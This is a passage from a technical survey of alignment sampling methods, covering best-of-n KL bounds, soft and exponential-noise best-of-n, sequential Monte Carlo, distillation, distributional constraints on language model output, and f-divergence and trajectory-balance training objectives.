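A simple formula limits how far best-of-n can move. Suppose no answer is likely enough to appear twice, and let u be an answer's quantile, the share of base-model answers that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL between these two distributions is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the second one, and the average of log u there is −1/n, so

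KL(best-of-n‖π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and it can be loose. If the base model gives two answers with equal probability and one is better, the KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing. The KL is also limited with any right-or-wrong checker. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the KL levels off at 2.3 nats as n grows. For the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.19 nats at n = 2 and 2.05 at n = 20, while the true values are 0.13 and 1.56. The formula is accurate when every individual answer is very improbable, as with long texts and a reward that rarely gives ties.

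*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under weaker assumptions that allow tied rewards, and shows that it is an equality when rewards are continuous and distinct. The published version, by Mroueh and Nitsure, extends the argument to other measures of divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also bound how often the best of n answers beats a single answer from the base model. All n + 1 answers are equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

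### When best-of-n equals the tilt

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ can be written as n·exp((n − 1)·log u), which is an exponential tilt. Best-of-n therefore samples exactly from the target distribution when the reward is replaced by the log of its quantile and the temperature is 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result with a correction for answers that can appear more than once.

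Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the rewards, so raising D's reward from 2 to 100 would change nothing, whereas the tilt at β = 1 would give D almost all the probability. The log-quantile also rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking and flattens at the top, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad answers than to find the best one. Best-of-2 multiplies A's probability by 0.5, B's and C's by 1.45, and D's by 1.95. The log of this multiplier rises by 1.06 from A to B but only 0.30 from B to D, although the original reward rises by 1 each time.

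The two methods give exactly the same distribution if the original reward is a rescaled log-quantile. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (October 2026) that, for distinct rewards, this is the only case. The share of base-model answers with reward at most l must equal exp((l − b)/((n − 1)β)) up to a maximum reward b, so rewards must thin out exponentially below b at a rate that matches n and β. No model with a finite set of answers satisfies this exactly, but with many equally likely answers and a reward of this shape, the KL between the two distributions is very small.

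Best-of-n and the tilted distribution also become similar for long texts, whatever the shape of the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this assuming that the base model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. The proof compares the tilted distribution that is Δ nats from the base model with best-of-n for n = exp(Δ). In an example with a three-token vocabulary, texts of only ten tokens and n of about 3, the two methods already gave very close average token frequencies.

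Real models don't choose tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones and the reward is a sum of local scores, such as penalties for repetition. They prove that the KL between the two distributions, divided by the length, goes to zero. The total KL could still grow, but more slowly than the length. A reward for a correct final answer doesn't fit the assumption that the reward is a sum of local scores.

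The number of draws in both theorems grows exponentially with length, so for long texts the theorems describe sampling with an impractical number of draws. They only loosely explain why best-of-n works well at n = 16.

Mroueh proved an upper bound on the KL from best-of-n to a tilt of the base model. The bound holds at finite n, but it is far too loose to help when n is small. In the four-answer example at n = 2, with the tilt that is log 2 nats from the base model, the bound is about 130 nats and the actual KL is 0.25 nats.

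### Softer selection among n drafts

Soft best-of-n draws n answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces it as a family that includes best-of-n as β approaches zero and the base model as β grows. For any fixed β, its output approaches p* as n increases. The forward KL from p* is at most

log(1 + c/n), where c = E[w²]/Z² − 1

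with w = exp(r/β) and the average taken over the base model. Here c is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, minus one, so strong tilts again need more samples. In the example, ten drafts bring the bound below 0.05 nats at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 it takes about 270.

In the same paper's example with three answers, best-of-n gets clearly less reward than the best possible for its KL until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n stays near the optimum because the developer can adjust β as well as n. *Temper and Tilt* describes another remedy, which draws n at random from a Poisson distribution and closely approximates the tilt if rewards are uniformly distributed.

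*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, September 2026) presents a selection rule that converges much faster. The rule adds independent, exponentially distributed noise to each draft's r/β and returns the draft with the highest total. Soft best-of-n does the same with Gumbel noise.

With exponential noise, the output is an exact draw from p* with probability 1 − ρⁿ, where ρ is the rejection rate of rejection sampling. The method is in effect rejection sampling that stops after at most n drafts and falls back on a noisy best-of-n if it rejects them all. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the probability of an exact draw is 49% with two drafts and 96% with ten. At β = 0.2, it is only 42% with ten drafts.

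| Sampler at β = 1 | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Exponential-noise best-of-2 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Exact tilt | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

With few drafts, both methods produce a weaker tilt than the developer asked for. On the three-answer example with ten drafts, Liu and colleagues measured a forward KL from the target of 0.0004 with exponential noise and 0.006 with soft best-of-n. The second figure is well below the theoretical bound of 0.045. They also prove that exponential noise never gives a lower expected reward than soft best-of-n at the same n and β. However, if the reward is flawed, exponential noise approaches a bad target with fewer drafts.

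The practical gain comes from stopping early. In guided speculative inference, a small model drafts n versions of the next reasoning step, and a larger model and a reward model score them. Exponential noise lets the system check drafts in random order and stop scoring once it accepts one. Compared with the same system using soft best-of-n, stopping early cut estimated computation by 14% at n = 2 and 39% at n = 16 with one family of models, and by 45% at n = 16 with another. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions changed by at most 0.8 points.

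Liu and colleagues cap the ratio between the two models' probabilities to give the score a maximum, which loses some of the exactness. Having the larger model write all the drafts was still more accurate. With the second family at n = 16, that method scored 65.9% against 61.8% and used less computation, but each step took about a quarter longer.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

All the samplers so far score only complete texts, so they spend as much computation on a draft that goes wrong early as on a good one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds that, in a simplified case where the reward is an average over independent tokens, choosing among n candidates for each token works much better than choosing among n whole texts. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best of n candidates for each block of text generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL to choosing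 among whole texts, with n ten times smaller.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies this idea to sampling from the target:

1. Start a set of partial texts and extend each by one token, or a few, from the base model.
2. Weight each partial text by how much its estimated prospects have changed.
3. Draw a new set of the same size, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising openings appear several times and poor ones disappear.
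4. Repeat until the texts are complete, then use the real reward for the final weights and pick one text in proportion to them.

The ideal estimate of an opening's prospects is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. Suppose again that A and D begin with one word, B and C begin with another, and β = 1. The average is 1.58 for A and D's word and 2.72 for B and C's. Of 100 partial texts, about 55 start with A and D's word, and resampling leaves about 42, which matches that word's share in the target. In the final weighting, A then gets 0.63, B and C get 1, and D gets 4.7. These weights are about as uneven as those for whole drafts from the base model. Resampling gains nothing here because the opening word doesn't show whether a text will end as A or D. The method needs fewer texts only when openings predict the final reward better.

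*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the term "twist function" for a function that approximates these averages. Earlier work on language models used statistics of each token or looked a few tokens ahead, which helps little when the reward depends on the finished text. The method reduces to soft best-of-n when the twist function gives every opening the same value.

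The sampling is exact only as the number of partial texts goes to infinity, and with a poor twist function, resampling may discard the openings that lead to the best answers. Resampling also copies openings, so the texts in one run may all begin with one of a few openings. A developer who wants several different answers to one prompt needs separate runs.

### Distilling best-of-n into the model

A developer can train a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n produces in n, so that the extra computation is done only once. Fine-tuning on the best answers, as Dong and colleagues did, minimizes the forward KL from the best-of-n distribution. Sessa and colleagues add the reverse KL, which they minimize by reinforcement learning with the log-quantile as the reward. To estimate an answer's quantile, they draw several answers from the base model and count how many score no higher than it. On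 a summarization task with n = 8, an equal mix of the two divergences lowered both, while training on either one alone did worse on the other.

Their final algorithm needs only two comparison answers, drawn from a slowly updated copy of the model. An answer that scores below both gets a reward of −log 16, and any other answer gets 0. An answer of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 16/4 = −log 2, the log of its true quantile. Because the copy keeps changing, each round builds on the last, and the KL from the base model rises steadily throughout training. Sessa and colleagues see this as an advantage because nobody has to choose β beforehand, but it also means the stopping time determines the target. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method gave more reward for a given KL than reinforcement learning at four values of β. Google used it to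 train the Gemma 1.1 models.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) minimize only the reverse KL. They trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and compared their method with three others. Half of the best trade-offs between reward and KL came from their models, but best-of-n itself did better than every trained model. Distillation thus cuts the compute for generation by a factor of n but loses some accuracy, and the trained model's outputs are also less varied, as with best-of-n.

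### Guaranteed generation

A trained model can't guarantee that every answer passes a check, because it gives every text some probability. Blocking a forbidden word at each step guarantees that the word never appears, but it gives a different distribution from discarding the answers that contain the word. If an opening leads to the word 90% of the time, discarding those answers removes most of the opening's probability, while blocking leaves it unchanged.

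*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that no efficient token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution in general, unless P = NP. In the paper's construction, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the checker tests the solution. To match the filtered distribution, a model would have to determine whether a puzzle is solvable before writing it.

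They therefore train a model a′ to approximate the filtered distribution g, then draw from a′ until an answer passes. The accepted answers follow g′, which is a′ restricted to passing texts, and

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

The first term on the right measures how inexact the sampling is, and the second measures how long we wait for a sample. Both are non-negative, so reducing the forward KL on the left lowers the upper limit on each.

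In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing", which the base model does once in 435 attempts. After training, the acceptance rate was 41.6%, or 2.4 draws per accepted text, and the output stayed close to the filtered distribution. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to give a story with a sad opening a very happy ending, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

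Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate without training, but the accepted texts were much less varied. They tended to put the word near the start, and their overlap in five-word sequences was 0.156, compared with 0.032 for the filtered distribution and 0.040 for the trained model. A final check can remove failures, but it can't restore passing answers that the model no longer produces.

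## Controlling the statistics of a model's whole output

So far, each reward has scored a single text. Some goals apply only to a model's output as a whole, such as "half of the biographies should be about women". A biography of a woman is no better or worse than one of a man, so a developer who scores one text at a time has nothing to reward. If every biography of a woman earned a reward of 1 and every other biography 0, a model trained to maximize the average reward would write only about women. With a KL penalty, the share about women would depend on β and the base model, and would be half only by chance.

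Khalifa and colleagues write such goals as constraints on averages. A feature φ assigns a number to every text, for example 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. The average of φ over the model's output is then the share of biographies about women, so the goal of making half of them about women becomes E[φ] = 0.5, which they call a distributional constraint. A pointwise constraint, which every text must satisfy, has the same form, because the average of a yes-or-no feature is 1 only if every text has the feature. Developers can combine the two kinds and ask, for instance, that all biographies be about scientists and half of them about women.

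### From averages to a target

Many distributions have the right averages. A model that only ever repeated two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, would meet the goal. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution q with the smallest KL(q‖π₀), which is the information projection again, now with several averages μ₁, …, μₖ. One Lagrange multiplier, λᵢ, enforces each average, and another, ν, makes the probabilities add to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

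log(q(x)/π₀(x)) + 1 = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x) + ν

Exponentiating both sides and collecting the constants into Z,

p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)) / Z

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Each choice of the λᵢ gives one member, and the target is the member with the desired averages.

With a single yes-or-no feature, the tilt multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(λ), as it does for a right-or-wrong checker. The base model in the main experiment wrote about women 7.4% of the time, or odds of about 1 to 12.5. Reaching even odds requires exp(λ) = 12.5, or λ ≈ 2.53, and the target is 0.65 nats from the base model. Every biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as likely, every biography of a man about half as likely, and the proportions within each group stay the same. A pointwise constraint sends λ to infinity, and the target becomes the base model with the failing texts filtered out.

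When there are several constraints, they interact. Suppose the four answers from the earlier example are four kinds of biography, and we want half the biographies to be about women and 40% to be about scientists.

| Biography | Base π₀ | Target p* |
|---|---|---|
| Man, not a scientist | 50% | 26.5% |
| Woman, not a scientist | 30% | 33.5% |
| Man, scientist | 15% | 23.5% |
| Woman, scientist | 5% | 16.5% |

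The multipliers are 0.75 for women and 1.08 for scientists. Without the second goal, the multiplier for women would be 0.62. It is higher here because most of the base model's scientists are men, so adding scientists also adds men. Only 41% of the scientists in the target are women, because neither goal requires balance within a profession. A developer who wants that balance has to add a constraint for it.

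### Fitting the multipliers

To control more than one feature, Khalifa and colleagues use self-normalized importance sampling on a batch of texts from the base model (20,000 in the biography experiments). They weight each text x by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)) and adjust λ by gradient descent until the weighted averages of the features match the goals. They can reuse the same batch for every value of λ because only the weights change.

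The search stopped when the squared distance between the averages and the goals fell below 0.01. With a single constraint, the average could miss its goal by up to ten percentage points. A search that started at λ = 0 would have stopped at about 40% women instead of 50%, so the target distribution itself may have fallen short of the goal before training began.

### The fitted multipliers are a reward

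If we set β = 1 and r(x) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x), the target is the ordinary reward-tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. So there is a reward whose optimum makes half of the biographies about women. In the experiment, that reward is 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for each biography of a man.

The right reward for texts about women depends on how often the base model already writes them, so it can't be set without first measuring that model. If the target is 50%, the reward is 0.85 for a model that writes about women 30% of the time and −0.41, a penalty, for one that does so 60% of the time. The reward also works only together with the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on distribution matching, hold that rewards for single texts can't define such goals. That is true if the rewards are fixed in advance, but rewards fitted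 to a particular base model can define them.

### The distributional policy gradient

To turn the target into a model that can write text, Khalifa and colleagues adapted the distributional policy gradient, an algorithm from 2019 by Parshakova and colleagues. It minimizes the forward KL, whose gradient is an average over texts from the target. Importance sampling replaces these with texts from a proposal q, a model that is easy to sample from:

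−∇KL(p*‖π_θ) = E_p*[∇log π_θ(x)] = E_q[ (p*(x)/q(x)) · ∇log π_θ(x) ]

Write P(x) for the unnormalized target, π₀(x) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)). As in reward-weighted regression, the updates don't need Z, so the algorithm uses P in place of p*. It works as follows:

1. Start with both the trained model and the proposal equal to the base model.
2. Draw texts from the proposal and give each the weight P(x)/q(x).
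3. Adjust the parameters to make each text more likely, in proportion to its weight.
4. After about 20,000 texts, estimate the forward KL from the target to the trained model and to the proposal. If the trained model is closer, use a copy of it as the new proposal.

Until the proposal is first replaced, the weights are exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)), and the method is reward-weighted regression on the base model's samples. If the proposal matched the target, all the weights would be equal and the method would become ordinary supervised training.

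Replacing the proposal matters most for rare features. GPT-2 uses the word "Vampire" in about one text in 10,000, so most batches of 2,048 texts from the original model don't contain it. Khalifa and colleagues compared fixed and updated proposals for three words, with frequencies of roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The model learned faster with updated proposals, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

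### The biography experiments

The base model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. A text counted as about a woman if enough of its pronouns were female, and word lists identified professions. The table shows six experiments.

| Experiment | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
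| Four averages | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Women and sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Women and art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Women and business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
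| Women and science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every feature moved in the right direction, and business, which started close to its goal, stayed close. Science, the rarest feature at the start, had the largest shortfalls.

### Seventeen single-text constraints

When a constraint applies to single texts, its feature can serve directly as the reward, so the method can be compared with reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues tested nine words, four word lists and four classifier labels, such as "very positive". Plain reinforcement learning soon satisfied the constraints but produced repetitive text far from GPT-2. When they used P(x) as the reward, the model for "very positive" wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. This is expected when a model is trained to maximize the target's probability rather than sample from it.

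Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, following Ziegler and colleagues, got slightly more reward than the distributional policy gradient, but it was less stable and its output was less diverse. For "very positive", two sentences made up about 80% of its samples. The distributional policy gradient came closest to the target and had the most diverse output overall.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than it seems. Both this study and the 2022 one by Korbak and colleagues used a KL target of 6 nats for the penalized runs, and in the later study all six runs ended within about 0.1 nats of it. GPT-2 uses a word from the politics list in 7% of its texts, so filtering for those words gives a KL divergence from GPT-2 of only 2.7 nats. The controller that holds the KL at the target therefore probably pushed the model much further than the constraint required. This doesn't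 apply to rare words, since filtering for "WikiLeaks" gives a KL above 6 nats.

### Why the results fell short

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 could fully satisfy a constraint if it had ideal training data. They sampled a million texts from it, which took about 48 hours, and fine-tuned it on most of the 4,600 that contained "amazing". When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, only 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised the share, but the model overfitted the examples. With so few examples, the result is weak evidence about what the network could represent. Still, the Gemma-2B model from the previous section, trained years later for the same word, reached only 41.6%.

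The forward KL also falls little as the model closes the last part of the gap. For a filtered target, the failures of a model whose output passes 56% of the time add only 0.58 nats to the forward KL, compared with 5.4 for the original GPT-2. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 36.7% cuts the forward KL, which training minimizes, from 0.65 to 0.04 nats, a reduction of about 94%. The loose stopping rule for λ may account for much of the remaining gap, but it can't explain why science ended at 20.1% instead of 40%, because that miss is larger than the rule allowed.

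### The baseline Z

The weights P(x)/q(x) are all positive, so each sampled text's update makes that text more likely, even if the model already writes it too often. These increases cancel out only on average over many texts. Even at the target, where every weight equals Z, a finite batch moves the model. Huang and colleagues analysed this sampling noise for fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues reduced this noise as reinforcement learning does, by subtracting the average. When the texts come from the model being trained, the average of P(x)/π_θ(x) is Z, so the update uses P(x)/π_θ(x) − Z, which leaves the average update unchanged. When the texts come from a separate proposal q, the amount to subtract is Z · π_θ(x)/q(x). Z stays the same throughout training, so its estimate can use every text drawn so far, whereas an average reward changes as the model learns and must be re-estimated.

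At the start of the biography experiment, with exp(λ) = 12.5, Z is about 1.85. Without the baseline, a biography of a woman has weight 12.5 and a biography of a man has weight 1. Subtracting the baseline changes these weights to about +10.7 and −0.85, so biographies of men become less likely. With the baseline, all weights are zero at the target, so the noise disappears.

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2. It lowered the variance of the gradient and brought the model closer to the base model in all ten tasks. The model satisfied the constraints better in seven, mostly by small margins, and its estimated forward KL from the target fell in nine. These KL estimates should be treated with caution because they come from importance sampling and a few are impossible. One penalized run has a forward KL of 0.00 although 32% of its texts fail the constraint, which alone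 implies at least 0.39 nats.

The baseline helped most clearly with small batches. In the "amazing" task with 256 texts per batch, the model reached 50% after a million samples with the baseline, and never reached it without the baseline. With 2,048 texts per batch, the model with the baseline took four million samples to reach 50%.

### Distributional control in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the distributional policy gradient. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as a way to learn a proposal distribution. However, newer methods do better for constraints on averages.

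*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) starts from the same target. One of its methods fits λ on base-model samples, treats the result as a reward and minimizes the reverse KL. The other minimizes the squared gap between the current averages and the goals, plus a small KL penalty, without fitting λ. Its optimum is also an exponential tilt of the base model, but its averages fall slightly short of the goals.

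They applied both methods to Gemma-2-9B, which made the lawyer a woman in only 18% of children's stories that opened by introducing a lawyer, although 41% of US lawyers were women in 2024. They set a separate goal of parity for each profession, because the output could be balanced overall but not within professions. At the same distance from the base model, the fitted reward did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method. The squared-gap method left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but moved further from the base model. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

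Rare features and large numbers of constraints remain difficult. Smith and colleagues tried to halve the frequency of an outcome in simulations with a simple diffusion model. They removed 80–90% of the error when the outcome started at 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%. With more than about 30 constraints, fitting λ usually failed because no reweighting of the base samples matched all the target averages at once. The squared-gap method still removed most of the error with a thousand constraints.

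Simpler approaches often fail. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, asked four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for texts about 39 occupations and measured the average gap between actual and desired shares. Stating the desired shares in the prompt widened the average gap for all four models. Direct preference optimization, aiming for an even split between men and women, gave the largest possible gap, 0.5, every time, meaning the models wrote about only one gender for each occupation. Preferences that favour each gender half the time imply equal rewards for both, so even perfect training would only have kept the reference model's ratio.

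The paper's own method has the model first pick a special token for the attribute, such as "female", and trains the probabilities of these tokens directly to match the goal. A second loss trains the model to write text that fits the token. This method reduced the average gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.267 to 0.085, though ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions already reduced it to 0.135. For Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were closer, at 0.116 and 0.131 respectively.

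*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a reward that changes as the model does. In the paper's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could usually name a distribution correctly but not sample from it. Asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Giving a group of answers one shared reward doesn't help in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's reward, which leaves zero.

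They instead reward each answer by twice the desired share of its category minus that category's share among the group's other answers, with the doubling applied to the whole difference. If the goal is half women and 10 of the other 63 biographies in a group are about women, the remaining biography gets a reward of about +0.68 if it is about a woman and about −0.68 if it is about a man. The rewards shrink toward zero near the goal, so there is no λ to fit.

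On 100 distributions from families that the model had not seen in training, the new reward reduced the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance from 0.589 to 0.376. Training directly on the stated probabilities reduced it to 0.406 but cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 48%, while the new reward left accuracy almost unchanged. In a separate experiment on survey answers and draws from an urn, the new reward lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test by about two points. Arabi and colleagues have so far applied the reward only where the possible outcomes form a short list, and leave free-form text to future work.

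## The choice of divergence when training toward the target

The distributional policy gradient minimizes the forward KL to the target, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL. This difference would not matter if the model could match p* exactly and training found the best parameters, because both divergences are zero at p* and positive everywhere else. In practice, the network may be unable to represent p*, and then different distributions minimize the two divergences. Training also ends after a limited number of noisy steps, so two methods with the same target can produce different models.

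Suppose the target gives "yes yes" and "no no" a probability of 49% each and the two mixed texts 1% each, but the model has to choose each word independently. The model with the lowest forward KL picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability for each word. It produces both likely texts, but half of its output is mixed, compared with 2% under the target. A model with the lowest reverse KL gives about 95% of its probability to one likely text and less than 0.1% to the other, although the target gives them equal probability.

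### A pseudo-reward for each divergence

Both KLs belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(π_θ‖p*) = Σ p*(x) · f( π_θ(x)/p*(x) )

The function f determines the penalty for each ratio between the model's probability and the target's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as used here, is the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two.

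Go and colleagues derived one gradient rule for the whole family. When the parameters change, each term of the sum changes by f′(π_θ/p*) · ∇π_θ, because p* cancels. Since ∇π_θ equals π_θ · ∇log π_θ,

∇D_f = E[ f′(π_θ(x)/p*(x)) · ∇log π_θ(x) ]

with the average taken over the model's own samples. This is the policy gradient with −f′(π_θ/p*) as the reward. Go and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward, because it depends on the model and changes as the model learns. The training loop stays the same for every divergence, and only the score of each text differs.

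In the table, ρ is p*(x)/π_θ(x), the ratio of target to model probability, and each pseudo-reward is shifted by a constant so that it is zero at ρ = 1. The shift does not affect the average update.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | Text 100 times too rare | Text 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | ρ − 1 | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | t · log t | log ρ | +4.6 | −4.6 |
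| Total variation | half of abs(1 − t) | +0.5 if ρ > 1, −0.5 if ρ < 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t · log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + ρ)/2) | +3.9 | −0.7 |

Forward KL gives a very large reward to text that the model under-produces relative to the target, but its penalty for over-produced text never exceeds 1, even for text that the target rules out. Under reverse KL, the penalty for over-produced text is unbounded, so the model learns to avoid text that is unlikely under the target. Under total variation, the size of the reward or penalty does not depend on the size of the error. Jensen–Shannon resembles reverse KL for under-produced text and forward KL for over-produced text.

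Text that the model under-produces also appears rarely in its samples. If the target gives a text a probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.1%, the text appears on average once in a thousand samples. The forward-KL reward of about 100 exactly offsets this rarity, since π_θ · ρ = p*. The reverse-KL reward of 4.6 is too small to do so, so a model trained on reverse KL is slow to raise the probability of an answer it has almost stopped producing.

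### The 2023 comparison

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They measured all four divergences from the target for each run. When the target was a filtered base model, they left out reverse KL as both an objective and a measure, because it is then infinite. In one task the reward was the log of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, with β = 0.1, so the target multiplies the base probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. Training on reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences, and the text had low entropy. The other objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

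Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference well but with little diversity, while forward KL tended to give more diversity but satisfy the preference less well. Jensen–Shannon fell in between and was never worse than another objective on both measures. On the sentiment task, Go and colleagues also tested larger models, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Larger models got higher scores, but the ranking of the divergences did not change.

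Go and colleagues found that models trained to minimize forward KL often ended with a higher forward KL than models trained on another divergence. This happened, for example, when the model had to use a particular word, from "amazing", which GPT-2 writes in one text in a thousand, to "Wikileaks", which it writes in about one in 125,000.

They suspect that the forward-KL pseudo-reward varies too much from sample to sample. But at the first step of such a task, the pseudo-reward takes only two values under any divergence, one for texts with the word and one for texts without it. Once training subtracts the average, all the divergences give the same update apart from its scale. The updates differ in more than scale later, when the ratio ρ varies among the texts that contain the word. If log ρ ranges from −3 to 3, so do the reverse-KL pseudo-rewards, but the forward-KL ones range from about −1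 to 19, so a few texts dominate each forward-KL update.

Larger batches reduced the variance, but forward KL still did worse. It also did worse when the target was a model with the same architecture, which the trained model could in principle match exactly, so an unreachable target can't be the whole explanation. In that test, the model trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy early and then recovered.

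Total variation has the opposite weakness. When Go and colleagues tried to even out how favourably GPT-2 wrote about two religious groups, the model started close to the target, so tiny differences kept flipping the pseudo-reward between +0.5 and −0.5, and training converged poorly.

### Trajectory balance

Later work on reasoning models mostly uses a squared loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule step by step, and training aims to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its score. The name comes from a picture of water. An amount Z enters at the start and splits at every choice, and the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its score. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule, but only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text.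 For a tilted language model, the condition is therefore Z · π_θ(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) for every text. Taking logs and squaring the gap gives the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = ( log Z_φ + log π_θ(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β )²

Z_φ is an estimate of Z learned alongside the model. The loss is zero for every text only if π_θ equals p* and Z_φ equals Z.

When the samples come from the model itself, this is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in another form. The term in brackets is log Z_φ minus the penalized reward divided by β, and Z_φ acts as the baseline. *Trajectory balance* (2022) showed in a simple case that the average gradient is that of the reverse KL, up to a constant factor. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved a more general version. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) showed that the loss with the base model included equals, up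 to a constant, the loss of Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning method from 2018.

Deleu and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which KL-penalized reinforcement learning had missed some of a target's clusters while trajectory balance recovered them all. The original comparison had used a reward that defined a different target. After correcting the reward and making a few other changes to keep the comparison fair, they found that reinforcement learning recovered the clusters as accurately as trajectory balance.

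The squared loss is more distinctive when the samples come from a source other than the current model, such as an older copy of it. A squared gap is smallest at zero regardless of how the text was sampled, so the method needs no importance weights, only a sampler that covers the target. Whitammer and colleagues found that this helps when the target has many separate peaks. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that the loss controls the sum of the forward and reverse KL if the training samples cover the target well.

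*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) extended the idea to every f-divergence by replacing the square with another convex function of Δ = log(π_θ/p*). For the forward KL, the function is exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1. The loss is then about 16 for a text that the model writes 20 times too rarely and about 2 for one it writes 20 times too often, whereas half the squared gap is 4.5 for both. On a grid with a reward peak in each corner, the model found all four peaks faster with the forward-KL loss than with the squared loss. With a loss that favors single peaks more strongly than reverse KL does, the model got stuck at the first peak it found.

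They also trained language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, using samples that were 50 updates old. The losses again traded entropy against reward, so the pattern of 2023 extends to models about nine times as large as the biggest GPT-2. (Researchers have also tried intermediate divergences on theorem proving, which the next section covers.)

### FlowRL and GFlowRL

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to long reasoning, with a small network that estimates log Z from the prompt. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that network with an average over the group of answers to each prompt. Both used Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Another language model gave the diversity score by rating how much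 the solution attempts differed, from 1 to 5.

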